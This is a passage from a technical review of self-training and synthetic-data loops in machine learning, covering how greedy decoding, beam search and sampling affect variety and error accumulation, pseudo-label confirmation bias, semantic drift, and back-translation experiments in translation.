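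This full recovery requires questions with one right answer. Ordinary text has many acceptable continuations, so a model trained on the mixture learns the mixture's frequencies, and some error remains. Even so, mixing 2% of original data into every round greatly reduced the damage when Dohmatob and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Llama 2 on its own continuations of Wikipedia passages, with temperature and top-p both at 0.9.

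### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding reduces each prompt's outputs to a single answer in one round. The next model gives that answer a probability of 1, so decoding from that model produces the same training set again. The same happens with the sentence that beam search returns. This suggests that, unlike with low-temperature sampling, the damage is heavy in the first round and then levels off.

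The plateau doesn't depend on perfect fitting. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, prove that greedy decoding always finds a sentence whose probability exceeds one half. Every word in such a sentence must itself have a probability above one half given the words before it, so it is the most likely word at that step. Once training has pushed the chosen sentence's probability above one half, greedy decoding will keep choosing it. But the argument covers only prompts that the loop has already answered. New prompts, or prompts taken from the model's own text, can let errors grow again.

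The choice made in the first round therefore matters a lot, and the most probable sentence is often a bad choice. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads, and nobody would ever see 100 in practice. Similarly, each word in a long sentence may be a likely choice while the sentence as a whole is quite unlike ordinary text.

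Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a dramatic case in machine translation. They built a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. It relies on the fact that adding a word can only lower a sentence's probability, so it can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model:

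| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. The probability of a twenty-word translation is the product of twenty word probabilities, and many good translations share the total probability. Even if each word has a probability of 0.8, the whole sentence has a probability of about 1%, so an empty translation with a probability of 2% ranks higher. For almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. Even with a larger, highly tuned model, this was true of 25.8% of sentences overall.

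Even with very short outputs forbidden, many of the highest-scoring outputs were still far too short. Dividing each output's score by its length fixed this, but exact search still failed to beat ordinary beam search.

Beam search works because it usually misses these sentences. Ending immediately is less probable than starting with one of the most likely first words, so the search drops the empty translation before the longer candidates become less probable than it. Wider beams miss these sentences less often, which can make the output worse. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows translation quality peaking at a beam of 10 and then falling as outputs become too short. Holtzman and colleagues report the same effect outside translation, where GPT-2 with a beam of 64 or more tended to end its text immediately after the prompt.

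Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the decoding rule, which seeks the most probable sentence, more than the model. Their translation models reproduced many statistics of the training data, but beam search output departed from those statistics. They conclude that the top sentence holds so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary", and recommend rules that take the whole distribution into account. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the top sentence is inadequate but asks what makes it bad. Low probability alone is weak evidence that a translation is bad, because any particular good translation of a long sentence is also very improbable.

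In a loop, exact search would therefore fill half of the first synthetic dataset with empty translations. Beam search avoids this, and perfect training on its output would remove the empty translation from the model. A sentence that beam search returned only because it missed the most probable one would then become the most probable in the second round. The loop preserves whatever beam search returns, including translations that are slightly too short and phrases that are too common.

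### Why a corpus can look varied

Srivastava separates variety within a context from variety between contexts with an identity. Take the model's next-word distributions in many contexts and average them. The collision probability of that average is

$$C_{\text{pooled}} = \bar{C} - V,$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average collision probability within a context and V measures how much the distributions differ between contexts. If a model gives 100 prompts 100 different fixed answers, then $\bar{C}$ is 1 and V is 0.99, so the pooled collision probability is only 0.01.

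Srivastava measured this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 200 passages from four books. At a temperature of 0.1, two draws in the same context matched 90% of the time on average. V was 0.88, so the pooled collision probability was about 2%.

Decoding can even increase this kind of variety while removing alternatives. Imagine ten contexts, each with its own favourite word at 60% and "the" at 40%. In the pooled text, "the" dominates, and the collision probability is 0.196. Greedy decoding removes "the" and leaves ten equally common words, which lowers the collision probability to 0.1. The corpus now looks more varied by this measure, but every context has lost its only alternative. Anyone who wants to know whether a loop has lost alternatives has to ask the model the same question several times. (Srivastava's GPT-2 experiments also found word types disappearing while the most common words became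 less dominant.)

### When sharpening improves a model

Moving probability toward outputs that a model already favours can also make the model more accurate. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening and use it to explain how a model can improve without outside feedback. Sharpening adds no information, but the model may already rate a good answer above the bad ones and still rarely produce it, because scoring an answer is easy while finding the highest-scoring one can be extremely hard.

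In the simplest version of Huang and colleagues' method, the model draws N answers to each prompt at temperature 1, keeps the one to which it assigns the highest probability, and trains on the results. This works only if the model's most probable answer is among the draws. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of that answer. If the probability is 2% for every prompt, the coefficient is 50, and 50 draws include the answer about 64% of the time. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that relies on drawing and scoring answers needs a number of draws at least proportional to this coefficient. Methods that explore deliberately can sometimes avoid needing this many draws. A second version of the method uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

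Ideally, the second version produces the original distribution raised to the power $1 + 1/\lambda$, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 9, that is the same power as one round at a temperature of 0.9. The same operation that destroys variety in Marchi's loop therefore produces improvement here, except that it applies to whole answers, so in the weather tree it would favour "Rain fell" over "It rained".

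The experiments give moderate support. Correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones in every combination of model and task where Huang and colleagues compared the two. After one round of training, Phi-3.5-Mini improved on its original greedy accuracy by a relative 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained about 9% on competition mathematics, with a wide margin of error. These results show that sharpening can work, but not how often, because they come from the best checkpoint during training and from combinations that had already looked promising.

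Choosing the most probable text failed when the model was weak at the task, because its probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. It also failed when the most probable answer was a short one that skipped the reasoning, much like the empty translations. Choosing the most common final answer usually worked better. This vote adds up all the lines of reasoning that lead to the same result, so a correct answer doesn't lose merely because there are many ways to write it out.

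Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on 70 of them and 40% on the other 30, so its expected score is 54. Ten rounds of sharpening at temperature 0.9 raise the score to about 60, and complete sharpening raises it to 70. But the fully sharpened model always gets the other 30 questions wrong, whereas before sharpening it would have produced the right answer within a few tries. Huang and colleagues found that 50 draws almost always included a correct answer on their tasks, so complete sharpening may remove many correct answers that a later check could have selected.

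## Theory: when wrong labels are averaged out and when they are reinforced

A retraining loop can pass mistakes from one model to the next, as well as lose variety. Whether the mistakes carry over depends on how the loop chose its labels and on what the rest of the data shows.

### One fixed guess or many random ones

Suppose a calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 80% on each of 100 yes/no questions, so "yes" is the right answer to 80 of them. Labelling every question "yes", as greedy decoding would, produces 20 wrong labels. Sampling each label from the model's probabilities produces 32 wrong labels on average, because 16 of the 80 true yeses become "no" and 16 of the 20 true noes become "yes".

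The random labels are less accurate, but their errors cancel, so about 80 of the 100 labels are still "yes", and a model trained on many such labels learns the 80/20 split. The errors in the fixed labels are all in the same direction, so the next model learns that "yes" is certain, and its probabilities no longer indicate that 20 of the answers are wrong.

Of the 32% error, 12 points come from the random draw and disappear under a majority vote over many draws. The other 20 points remain because the model favours "yes" on every question, however often it is sampled. Only further information, such as a real label, a check or the answer to a similar question, can reduce them.

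A third option is a soft label, which records the probabilities themselves instead of a single answer. On average, it has the same effect as random labels without the noise. Hard labels, which name only the most probable answer, push the model towards certainty, and they push hardest where it is closest to guessing. Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues (2021), in *Segmentation with mixed supervision*, compared this push with that of entropy minimisation, a gentler way of making predictions more confident. For a two-way choice where the model gives its favourite a probability p, the push on the model's score is

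$$1-p \quad \text{(hard label)}, \qquad p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p} \quad \text{(entropy minimisation)}.$$

The two are similar at p = 80% (0.20 and 0.22) but far apart at 51% (0.49 and 0.01). Liu and colleagues argue that hard labels therefore turn uncertain early guesses into errors that training can't recover from.

Many loops keep only confident labels to avoid this. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *DMT*, measured the effect with an image classifier trained on 4,000 labelled photos from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. On 1,000 other images, 12.9% of its labels were wrong. To get the error below 3%, the least confident 60% had to be discarded, and even the most confident 20% contained some mistakes. Selection therefore leaves far fewer errors, but the model is confident in those that remain, so a stricter threshold is a poor way to find them. Feng and colleagues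 conclude that a model can correct itself only by ignoring some of its uncertain predictions.

### Error from one round to the next

A simple recursion illustrates what can happen over several rounds. Let $e_t$ be the share of wrong answers at round t, and suppose that

$$e_{t+1} = a + g\,e_t,$$

where a is the new error that each round introduces and g is the amount of error that each unit of inherited error produces. If g is below 1, the error settles at a/(1 − g). With a = 2%, it settles at 4% for g = 0.5 and at 20% for g = 0.9. The table starts from a model with 10% error.

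| g | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 11.0% | 14.1% | 16.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | rises 2 points per round |
| 1.1 | 13.0% | 28.3% | 57.8% | explodes |

The same 2% of new error therefore improves one model and ruins another. The starting point matters too: at g = 0.9, a model that began with 30% error would improve. (An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the formula must eventually fail for g of 1 or more.)

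In a real loop, g is not constant and can't be determined in advance. It falls when real labels stay in the training set, when a verifier removes wrong answers, or when similar examples with correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. It rises when the model has enough capacity and training time to memorise every label, when it starts from weights that already contain the mistake, and when one wrong answer makes others more likely. Regression with replaced labels, where error grows by the same amount every round, corresponds to g = 1.

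### Confirmation bias

Researchers who train classifiers on pseudo-labels call the reinforcement of mistakes confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines it as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. In that paper, the network generated new labels for the unlabelled images after every pass through the data. A wrong label became a training target, which made the network more confident in the mistake and led it to produce the same label again.

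They tested two remedies on CIFAR-10. The first guaranteed at least 16 images with real labels in each training batch of 100. An ordinary batch would contain about one, because only 500 images in the dataset were labelled. The second, mixup, trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, which discourages extreme confidence. The table shows the error on held-out images.

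| Training method | 500 real labels | 4,000 real labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 real labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Networks trained only on the real labels had error rates of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling seems to have made the classifier worse with 500 labels and clearly made it better with 4,000. The first comparison is less certain because the networks without pseudo-labels also benefited from extra image distortions and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

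How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. With 500 labels, the same combination gave 13.7% error on one architecture and 29.5% on another. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias worsens as labels become scarcer, and that more accurate pseudo-labels early in training improve the final result.

Arazo and colleagues got better results from soft labels than from hard ones, as the 80/20 example would suggest. Feng and colleagues, however, did not get good performance from soft labels. A soft label preserves the model's uncertainty, but training on it changes the model little, so the model needs another source of improvement.

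One possible source is a second model. In Feng and colleagues' method, one network labels images for another, and a label counts for less when the second network assigns it a low probability. If the second network is more confident in a different answer, the label is ignored. This lowers g only if the two networks make different mistakes, so Feng and colleagues start them from different random weights or train them on different subsets of the labelled data.

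The same problem arises with text. *PIEClass* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) trains classifiers from category names alone, with no labelled documents. It reports that 15% to 50% of such pseudo-labels are usually wrong, and warns that a classifier trained on wrong labels will probably repeat them with high confidence. Each round of training therefore starts again from the original pretrained weights, selects all the pseudo-labels afresh and keeps only those on which several classifiers agree.

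On business reviews, this raised accuracy from 82.0% for the pretrained model to 95.7%, matching a classifier trained on real labels. On a news dataset with five topics, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 81.6%, well short of the 96.5% reached with real labels. Checking whether classifiers agree cannot reveal a mistake they all make, and shared mistakes are more likely when the classifiers start from the same pretrained model.

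### Semantic drift

Before neural networks dominated the field, programs that built word lists failed in a similar way. In bootstrapping, a program starts with a few seed words from a category, finds text patterns around them, uses the patterns to collect more words, and repeats the process with the new words. Murphy and Curran, in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, describe how the collected words quickly drift in meaning from the seeds, a problem called semantic drift. Their remedy was to build lists for several categories at once and allow each word in only one.

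In *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, McIntosh and Curran (2009) describe a list of women's first names that turns into a list of flowers after it picks up "Iris" and "Rose". Here g can exceed 1, because one ambiguous word can add several patterns, and each pattern can add many wrong words.

McIntosh and Curran ran a program of this kind on medical abstracts for ten categories, such as antibodies and tumours. Each list began with five seeds and grew by five words a round for 200 rounds. On average, 90.3% of the first 200 words were correct, compared with 82.3% of words 401 to 600 and 62.0% of words 801 to 1,000.

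Part of this decline could have come from a shortage of correct words rather than drift. To separate the two, we can use McIntosh and Curran's results with a filter that rejected candidates resembling the most recent words much more than the earliest ones. Inside the loop, the filter raised the accuracy of words 801 to 1,000 from 62.0% to 79.3%, so many correct words were still available. When they applied it to the finished list instead, accuracy was 62.1%. The filter removed many wrong words from the list, but the drifted patterns had already collected other wrong words, which took their places.

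McIntosh and Curran drew 50 random sets of seeds from the program's own first list, ran the program again from each set, and combined the results by vote. This also helped, raising the accuracy of the last 200 words to 72.1%, even though some of the new seeds were wrong. Voting averages out mistakes that occur in only a few runs, but not those that most runs share.

*Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms* (Komachi, Kudo and colleagues, 2008) traced drift to the same cause as a known problem in HITS, an algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. In a simplified version of bootstrapping, each round multiplies the words' scores by the same matrix and rescales them. After many rounds, almost any set of seeds produces the same ranking, which favours words that share many patterns with other well-connected words. Even correct seeds can therefore lose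 their influence. Text generation has no fixed matrix, but a loop in which a model also writes its own prompts could drift similarly, since each round's topics would depend on the last round's output.

### When neighbouring examples correct a label

Self-training can also remove errors, even without new real labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves this for classification under three main conditions.

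The first is expansion. Two inputs are neighbours if small changes, such as slightly distorting an image, can make them overlap. Expansion by a factor c means that any small enough set V of inputs from one class has neighbours covering at least c times as much of that class:

$$P(\text{neighbours of } V) \geq \min\{c\,P(V),\, 1\}.$$

The wrongly labelled inputs must therefore have many correctly labelled neighbours. The second condition, separation, is that small changes alter the true class of at most a small share μ of inputs. Finally, training must reward the new classifier for giving the same answer when an input changes slightly. The classifier then can't fit the wrong labels without contradicting the correct labels of neighbouring inputs, so it usually does better by not fitting the wrong ones.

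For the best classifier under their training objective, Wei and colleagues prove that

$$\text{new error} \leq \frac{2}{c-1} \times \text{pseudo-label error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

This bound has the same form as the recursion, with g = 2/(c − 1). If c = 5 and μ = 0.8%, then g is 0.5 and a is 2%, so one round would cut an error of 10% to at most 7%. At c = 3, g would be 1, so the theorem requires c to be above 3, and in each class, fewer than a third of the labels can be wrong. The theorem covers only one round, and repeating it requires checking every class again, because the overall error can be low even when most labels in one class are wrong.

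The conditions are plausible for images. Wei and colleagues searched the output of an image generator and found that typical misclassified pictures had close neighbours that were classified correctly. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a related result for linear classifiers. Given a suitable starting point and enough unlabelled data, self-training reaches the true rule with fewer labelled examples than ordinary training needs.

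Free text fits this theory poorly. Many different continuations can be right, so there is no single class to recover, and a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Questions with one short answer fit better, because rewording the question should not change the answer. Adding noise to the input or the network during training also encourages consistency, which may be why dropout mattered in He and colleagues' translation experiments.

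### Self-distillation as smoothing

Retraining can remove noise even when the inputs never change. In self-distillation, a model trains on the original inputs with its own predictions as labels, and this can be repeated. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses this process for curve fitting. Each round finds the smoothest function whose average squared error on the current labels stays within a fixed tolerance.

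Any such fit is a sum of components, some smooth and some wiggly. A round multiplies each component by

$$\frac{d}{c_t + d},$$

where d is large for components that the method favours and $c_t$ is the strength of smoothing in that round. If $c_t$ stayed at 1, a component with d = 9 would keep 90% of its size per round and one with d = 1 would keep 50%. After five rounds, 59% of the first would remain but only 3% of the second. If the second is mostly noise, the fit has improved. After 20 rounds, however, only 12% of the first would remain.

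The labels shrink until a function that is zero everywhere satisfies the tolerance, and the solution collapses. In Mobahi and colleagues' example of a noisy sine wave sampled at 11 points, the fit first improved, then became too flat, and collapsed after three rounds of self-distillation. If the model instead fits its labels exactly, the labels stay the same from one round to the next.

Mobahi and colleagues also ran more than ten rounds with two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on new images rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. The same pattern appeared with cross-entropy loss, which the theory does not cover. The theory describes very wide networks best. It also assumes that each round trains on the previous model's full predictions, whereas most text loops train on sampled or decoded text, so it applies more directly to training on soft labels than to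 ordinary retraining on generated text.

### Denoising, forgetting and when to stop

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, derived a similar rise and fall for linear regression with more parameters than training examples. The first model learns from noisy real labels. Each later model learns from the previous model's predictions on a new set of inputs, with no added noise.

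Each batch of n inputs covers only n of the p directions in which a model with p parameters can vary. The new model copies the old one in those directions and is set to zero in the rest. Errors from the original noise are spread over all directions, so each round removes a share of them. A real pattern fades more slowly if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, because almost every batch covers that direction.

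In the simplest case, the true pattern has size r and lies along one direction with variance s, while every other direction has variance 1. Let τ = p/n − 1, and let κ = s/(s + τ), which is the share of the pattern that each fit preserves. The expected error after t rounds is the sum of a systematic part $B_t$, which grows as the model forgets the pattern, and a random part $V_t$:

$$B_t = s\,r^2\,(1-\kappa^{t+1})^2, \qquad V_t = \frac{V_{t-1}}{1+\tau} + \frac{\tau\,\kappa^{2t+2}\,r^2}{s}.$$

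The starting value $V_0$ is σ²/τ plus a small term that does not depend on the noise, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the real labels. With s = 25, r = 1, σ² = 4 and twice as many parameters as examples, the formulas give these errors:

| Round | Systematic | Random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
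| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The total error falls by almost three quarters in the first three rounds, then rises, and by round 13 it is higher than at the start. This U-shaped curve appears because noise fades faster than the pattern. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, both fade at the same rate, and repeated rounds either always help or always hurt.

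Wu and colleagues also give a stopping rule, iterated generalised cross-validation, that needs no separate validation set. It estimates the error after each round from the original noisy labels, corrects for the first model having been trained on those labels, and selects the round with the lowest estimate. They prove that, for large datasets in their setting, the estimate approaches the true error plus the constant σ², which does not affect which round has the lowest value.

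They then tested the pattern on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a standard image network. Each round trained a new network on 10,000 images that earlier rounds had not used. With 40% of the first round's labels deliberately corrupted, the error on clean test images fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds, then rose to 45.0%. With 80% corrupted, the error fell throughout the four rounds. The rise in the 40% run is small, but the difference between the runs fits the theory's prediction that loops with noisier starting labels benefit from more rounds.

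A text loop can satisfy the assumption of new inputs by using new prompts each round, and fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset often involves more parameters than examples. The assumption that noise enters only at the start is harder to meet. Pure sampling adds fresh noise every round, while greedy decoding avoids that noise but replaces the model's probabilities with a single answer, which the linear theory does not cover. The formula for the stopping rule also depends on the linear model, so the closest practical equivalent for a language model is to test the model from each round on held-out real examples and keep the best model.

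## Experiments in translation and speech

Researchers first compared beam search and sampling as sources of training data in 2018, in machine translation, and found that sampling worked better. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2018) credits Imamura, Fujita and Sumita with the same finding at about the same time. Both studies used back-translation, in which a model writes only the input side of each training pair. A year later, He and colleagues found beam search slightly better for forward self-training, in which the model writes the output side.

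Suppose we want to train a model to translate English into German. In back-translation, we start from real German, and a second model writes the English. The final model reads synthetic English but learns to write real German, so a garbled English sentence is only a difficult input. In forward self-training, we start from real English and the model writes the German, so a garbled German sentence becomes an example for it to imitate.

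Pure sampling garbles a lot. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Diverse Translation by Manipulating Multi-Head Attention*, translated Chinese into English with both rules. Beam search scored 44.3 BLEU against human translations and pure sampling scored 20.6. But beam search's alternative translations of a sentence were nearly identical, with a BLEU of 84.0 against one another, compared with 10.7 for the samples. (The comparison flatters beam search a little, because its quality score is for the top output and the sampling score is an average over five.)

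### Back-translation

Edunov and colleagues had 5.2 million real English–German sentence pairs and a large collection of German news. They used a German–English model to translate 24 million of the German sentences into English with greedy decoding, beam search (k = 5), top-k sampling (k = 10) and pure sampling. They also tried adding noise to the beam search output by deleting a tenth of the words, replacing another tenth with a blank and moving words by up to three positions. For each synthetic set, they then trained a new English–German model on that set and the real pairs.

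The table gives the average BLEU of these models on five test sets. It also gives results from a separate, smaller experiment in which Edunov and colleagues measured how predictable each kind of English was to a simple language model trained on human text.

| Synthetic English added | BLEU of final model | Perplexity of the English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 75 (human English) |
| Beam search | 31.8 | 72 |
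| Greedy decoding | 32.0 | – |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 32.9 | 87 |
| Pure sampling | 33.5 | 500 |
| Beam search plus noise | 33.4 | 2,824 |

Beam search produced English with the perplexity closest to that of human text, but it made the worst training data of the five methods. Edunov and colleagues think its output was too regular. After five passes through the data, the model's training perplexity on the beam-search pairs was below 2, so there was little more to learn from them. Using the real pairs more often in training also improved models trained on greedy or beam-search data, but was unnecessary for models trained on sampled data.

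Sampling still beat beam search with 640,000 real sentence pairs, but beam search did better when there were only 80,000. The likely reason is that the model that generated the English was much weaker with less data, scoring 13.5 BLEU instead of 24.3. A sample from such a weak model may have so little to do with the German sentence that a model trained on the pair learns almost nothing about translation from it.

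Edunov and colleagues also started with 640,000 sentence pairs and added millions of German sentences, using either human English translations or ones sampled from a model. The sampled translations gave 83% of the human translations' improvement on news and 67% on a mixture of text types.

### Variety or a marker

Edunov and colleagues attribute the success of sampling and noise to a richer set of inputs. However, scrambling the words of a beam-search translation worked just as well as sampling, even though it adds no new translations. In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) proposed that noise marks the synthetic English, so the model can tell it from real English and treat the two differently.

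They first tested how much damage the noise does by scrambling every English sentence in the real training pairs. BLEU on ordinary test sentences fell only from 28.1 to 25.6, so the noise leaves most of the information intact. They then replaced the noise with a tag, a single reserved token at the start of every synthetic sentence. The table shows average BLEU on English–German with 24 million synthetic pairs.

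| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 32.1 |
| Real pairs + beam search | 33.1 |
| Real pairs + noised beam search | 34.7 |
| Real pairs + tagged beam search | 34.8 |
| Beam search only | 31.2 |
| Noised beam search only | 30.3 |
| Real pairs and beam search, both noised | 32.1 |
| The same, with a tag on the synthetic pairs | 33.5 |

The tag gave the same benefit as the noise. Noise lowered the score of a model trained on synthetic pairs alone by about a point, though it should have helped there too if it made the data richer. When Caswell and colleagues also noised the real pairs, so that noise no longer distinguished them from the synthetic ones, adding the tag recovered 1.5 points.

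A marker helps because machine-written English has habits that real English lacks. It tends to follow the German word order, for instance, which can teach the model to translate word by word. Caswell and colleagues saw signs of this in the model trained on unmarked data, where each output word drew mainly on the input word in the same position. On English–French, with 41 million real pairs, unmarked back-translation lowered BLEU from 32.8 to 29.2, and the tag turned that loss into a gain, at 34.1. (They suspected that something in their French set-up was not optimal, since their scores were lower than those of Edunov and colleagues.)

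None of these experiments used pure sampling. They explain why noise helps, but sampling could still help for a different reason.

Later work mostly supports the marker explanation. In *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a large multilingual translation project, tags improved the results, and separate tags for different kinds of synthetic data improved them further. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) instead separated the data by training on synthetic pairs first and real pairs afterwards, and beat tagging by more than one BLEU point in each language tested.

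But a tag may signal more than the presence of machine errors. In *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a French–English model learned to predict whether a sentence had originally been French. It was right 69% of the time on test sentences that people had written or translated, which contained no machine noise. The model must have used differences in topic, or the stilted style that human and machine translations share.

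### When samples contain random words

Another complication is label smoothing, a common training method that teaches a model to spread a little of its probability over the whole vocabulary. Beam search ignores these tiny probabilities, but pure sampling draws from them. Graça, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation*, found that label smoothing moved about 7% of the probability at each step to words outside the top 100. At that rate, a 20-token sentence has about a 77% chance of containing at least one such word from this source alone. In one of their examples, a sampled translation began correctly but then drifted into unrelated words about golf, palaces and diesel.

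They tested the effect by splitting a German–English dataset into one million real pairs and 4.9 million English sentences whose human German translations they set aside. This let them compare synthetic German with human German for the same sentences. The averages below cover their three test sets.

| German side of the added pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 |
| Pure sampling | 33.1 |
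| Pure sampling, generator trained without label smoothing | 33.2 |
| Sampling only from words with a probability of at least 10% | 34.3 |
| Sampling from the 50 best beam-search outputs | 34.3 |
| Human translations | 35.4 |

Sampling did not beat beam search here. Removing label smoothing made the samples almost indistinguishable from human German in how varied the word translations were and how hard the pairs were to learn, but it barely changed BLEU. Realistic variety was therefore not enough to make good training data. Restricting the samples to likely words worked better.

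With all 5.9 million real pairs, the result depended on the translation direction. For English into German, sampling from a generator without label smoothing beat beam search by 0.9 points on the 2017 test and 0.4 on the 2018 test. For German into English, the same method tied with beam search on the 2017 test and scored 1.1 points lower on the 2018 test. The advantage for sampling that Edunov and colleagues reported therefore doesn't always hold. They also used label smoothing, so their samples probably contained stray words too, which may have acted as an accidental marker.

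### Different words or different structures

In *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Burchell, Birch and Heafield (2022) asked what kind of variety matters. They worked with Turkish (202,000 real sentence pairs with English) and Icelandic (about 4 million), and generated three translations of each of three million sentences. Besides using beam search and sampling, they fine-tuned three models, each favouring a different sentence structure, to get translations that differed more in grammar than in vocabulary.

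Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 nearly always gave the best final model, gaining an average of 2.9 BLEU over training on real pairs alone. Pure sampling was usually slightly worse. Beam search gained 2.2 points, but it used only one translation per sentence and so a third as much synthetic data. Sampling three translations of each sentence often worked better than adding six million new sentences translated by beam search, perhaps because the model is less likely to memorise a pair when the input keeps changing.

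The sentence-structure models did worse than sampling, and Burchell and colleagues conclude that varied wording matters more than varied grammar. The evidence for this is fairly weak. On a scale where 100 means no shared wording, the structure-based translations from Turkish scored 42, against 79 for top-p sampling, but those from Icelandic scored 77, against 89. The structure-based translations from Icelandic also varied a lot in wording, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two kinds of variety.

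Burchell and colleagues also split the test sets by original language. All the back-translation gains were much larger when the input was itself a translation than when it was original text. Since most users translate original text, an average BLEU score can exaggerate how much back-translation helps them. Top-p sampling suffered least from this problem.

### Forward self-training

He et al. trained a translation model with synthetic text on the output side. They kept 100,000 English–German pairs from a standard dataset, hid the German side of the other 3.8 million, and had the model translate the English side of those pairs. In each round, they trained the model first on the synthetic pairs and then on the real ones.

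Pure samples should teach such a model nothing, since the average gradient is zero if training continues from the weights that produced them. To see why, write $p(y|x)$ for the probability of output y given input x. The average push on the weights is then

$$\sum_y p(y|x)\,\nabla \log p(y|x) = \sum_y \nabla p(y|x) = \nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. For example, suppose the model gives one translation a probability of 80% and another 20%. Each example of the first raises its score by an amount proportional to 0.2, and each example of the second lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.8. With four examples of the first for every one of the second, the pushes cancel. Beam search returns the first translation every time, so nothing cancels.

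The results after one round, starting from the baseline's weights, were as follows:

| Synthetic German | Dropout on synthetic pairs | BLEU after synthetic pairs | BLEU after real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 15.6 |
| Beam search | yes | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Pure sampling | yes | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Beam search | no | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Pure sampling | no | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Beam search, noised English | no | 15.8 | 17.9 |
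| Beam search, noised English | yes | 16.6 | 19.3 |

Without dropout, training on samples left the model almost unchanged, as expected from the argument. Using beam search instead of sampling added 0.3 to 0.5 points, and dropout added 1.0 to 1.2.

The argument does not hold with dropout, because the model that learns from the labels differs slightly from the one that produces them. The full network translates the sentence, and a version with some units randomly switched off is then trained to produce the same translation. Like noise on the English side, this encourages consistent translations of similar inputs.

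To show how this affects mistakes, He and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 99, using only 250 solved examples. They measured how much its answers fluctuated between neighbouring sums. One round of self-training on 4,000 unsolved problems lowered this figure from 9.1 to 8.2. It also lowered the average error, measured after further training on the solved examples, from 7.6 to 6.2. Adding noise by swapping the two input numbers lowered the figures to 7.3 and 4.5.

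Wrong answers surrounded by good ones tended to improve, much as the theory of neighbouring examples predicts, but some good answers got worse because their neighbours were wrong. Smoothing alone therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, and He and colleagues relied on the final training on real examples to correct the damage.

New inputs improved translation much more than reusing the original ones. Relabelling the original 100,000 English sentences with noise added raised BLEU by only 0.4 points, while 100,000 new sentences raised it by 1.0 and 3.8 million raised it by 3.7. Surprisingly, pairing the noised English with the real German lowered BLEU to 11.3. He et al. suggest that the model's own translations are simpler and so easier to learn from noised input.

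Over three rounds with beam search, ordinary self-training rose to about 3 points above the baseline, and the version with noised inputs rose to more than 6. Errors didn't accumulate, but each round started from fresh weights and ended with training on the real pairs. When He and colleagues mixed the real and synthetic pairs instead, the noised version reached 18.8 after three rounds, compared with 21.8 when the real pairs came last. They compared beam search and sampling for only one round, so the experiment doesn't show whether the small difference between them would grow.

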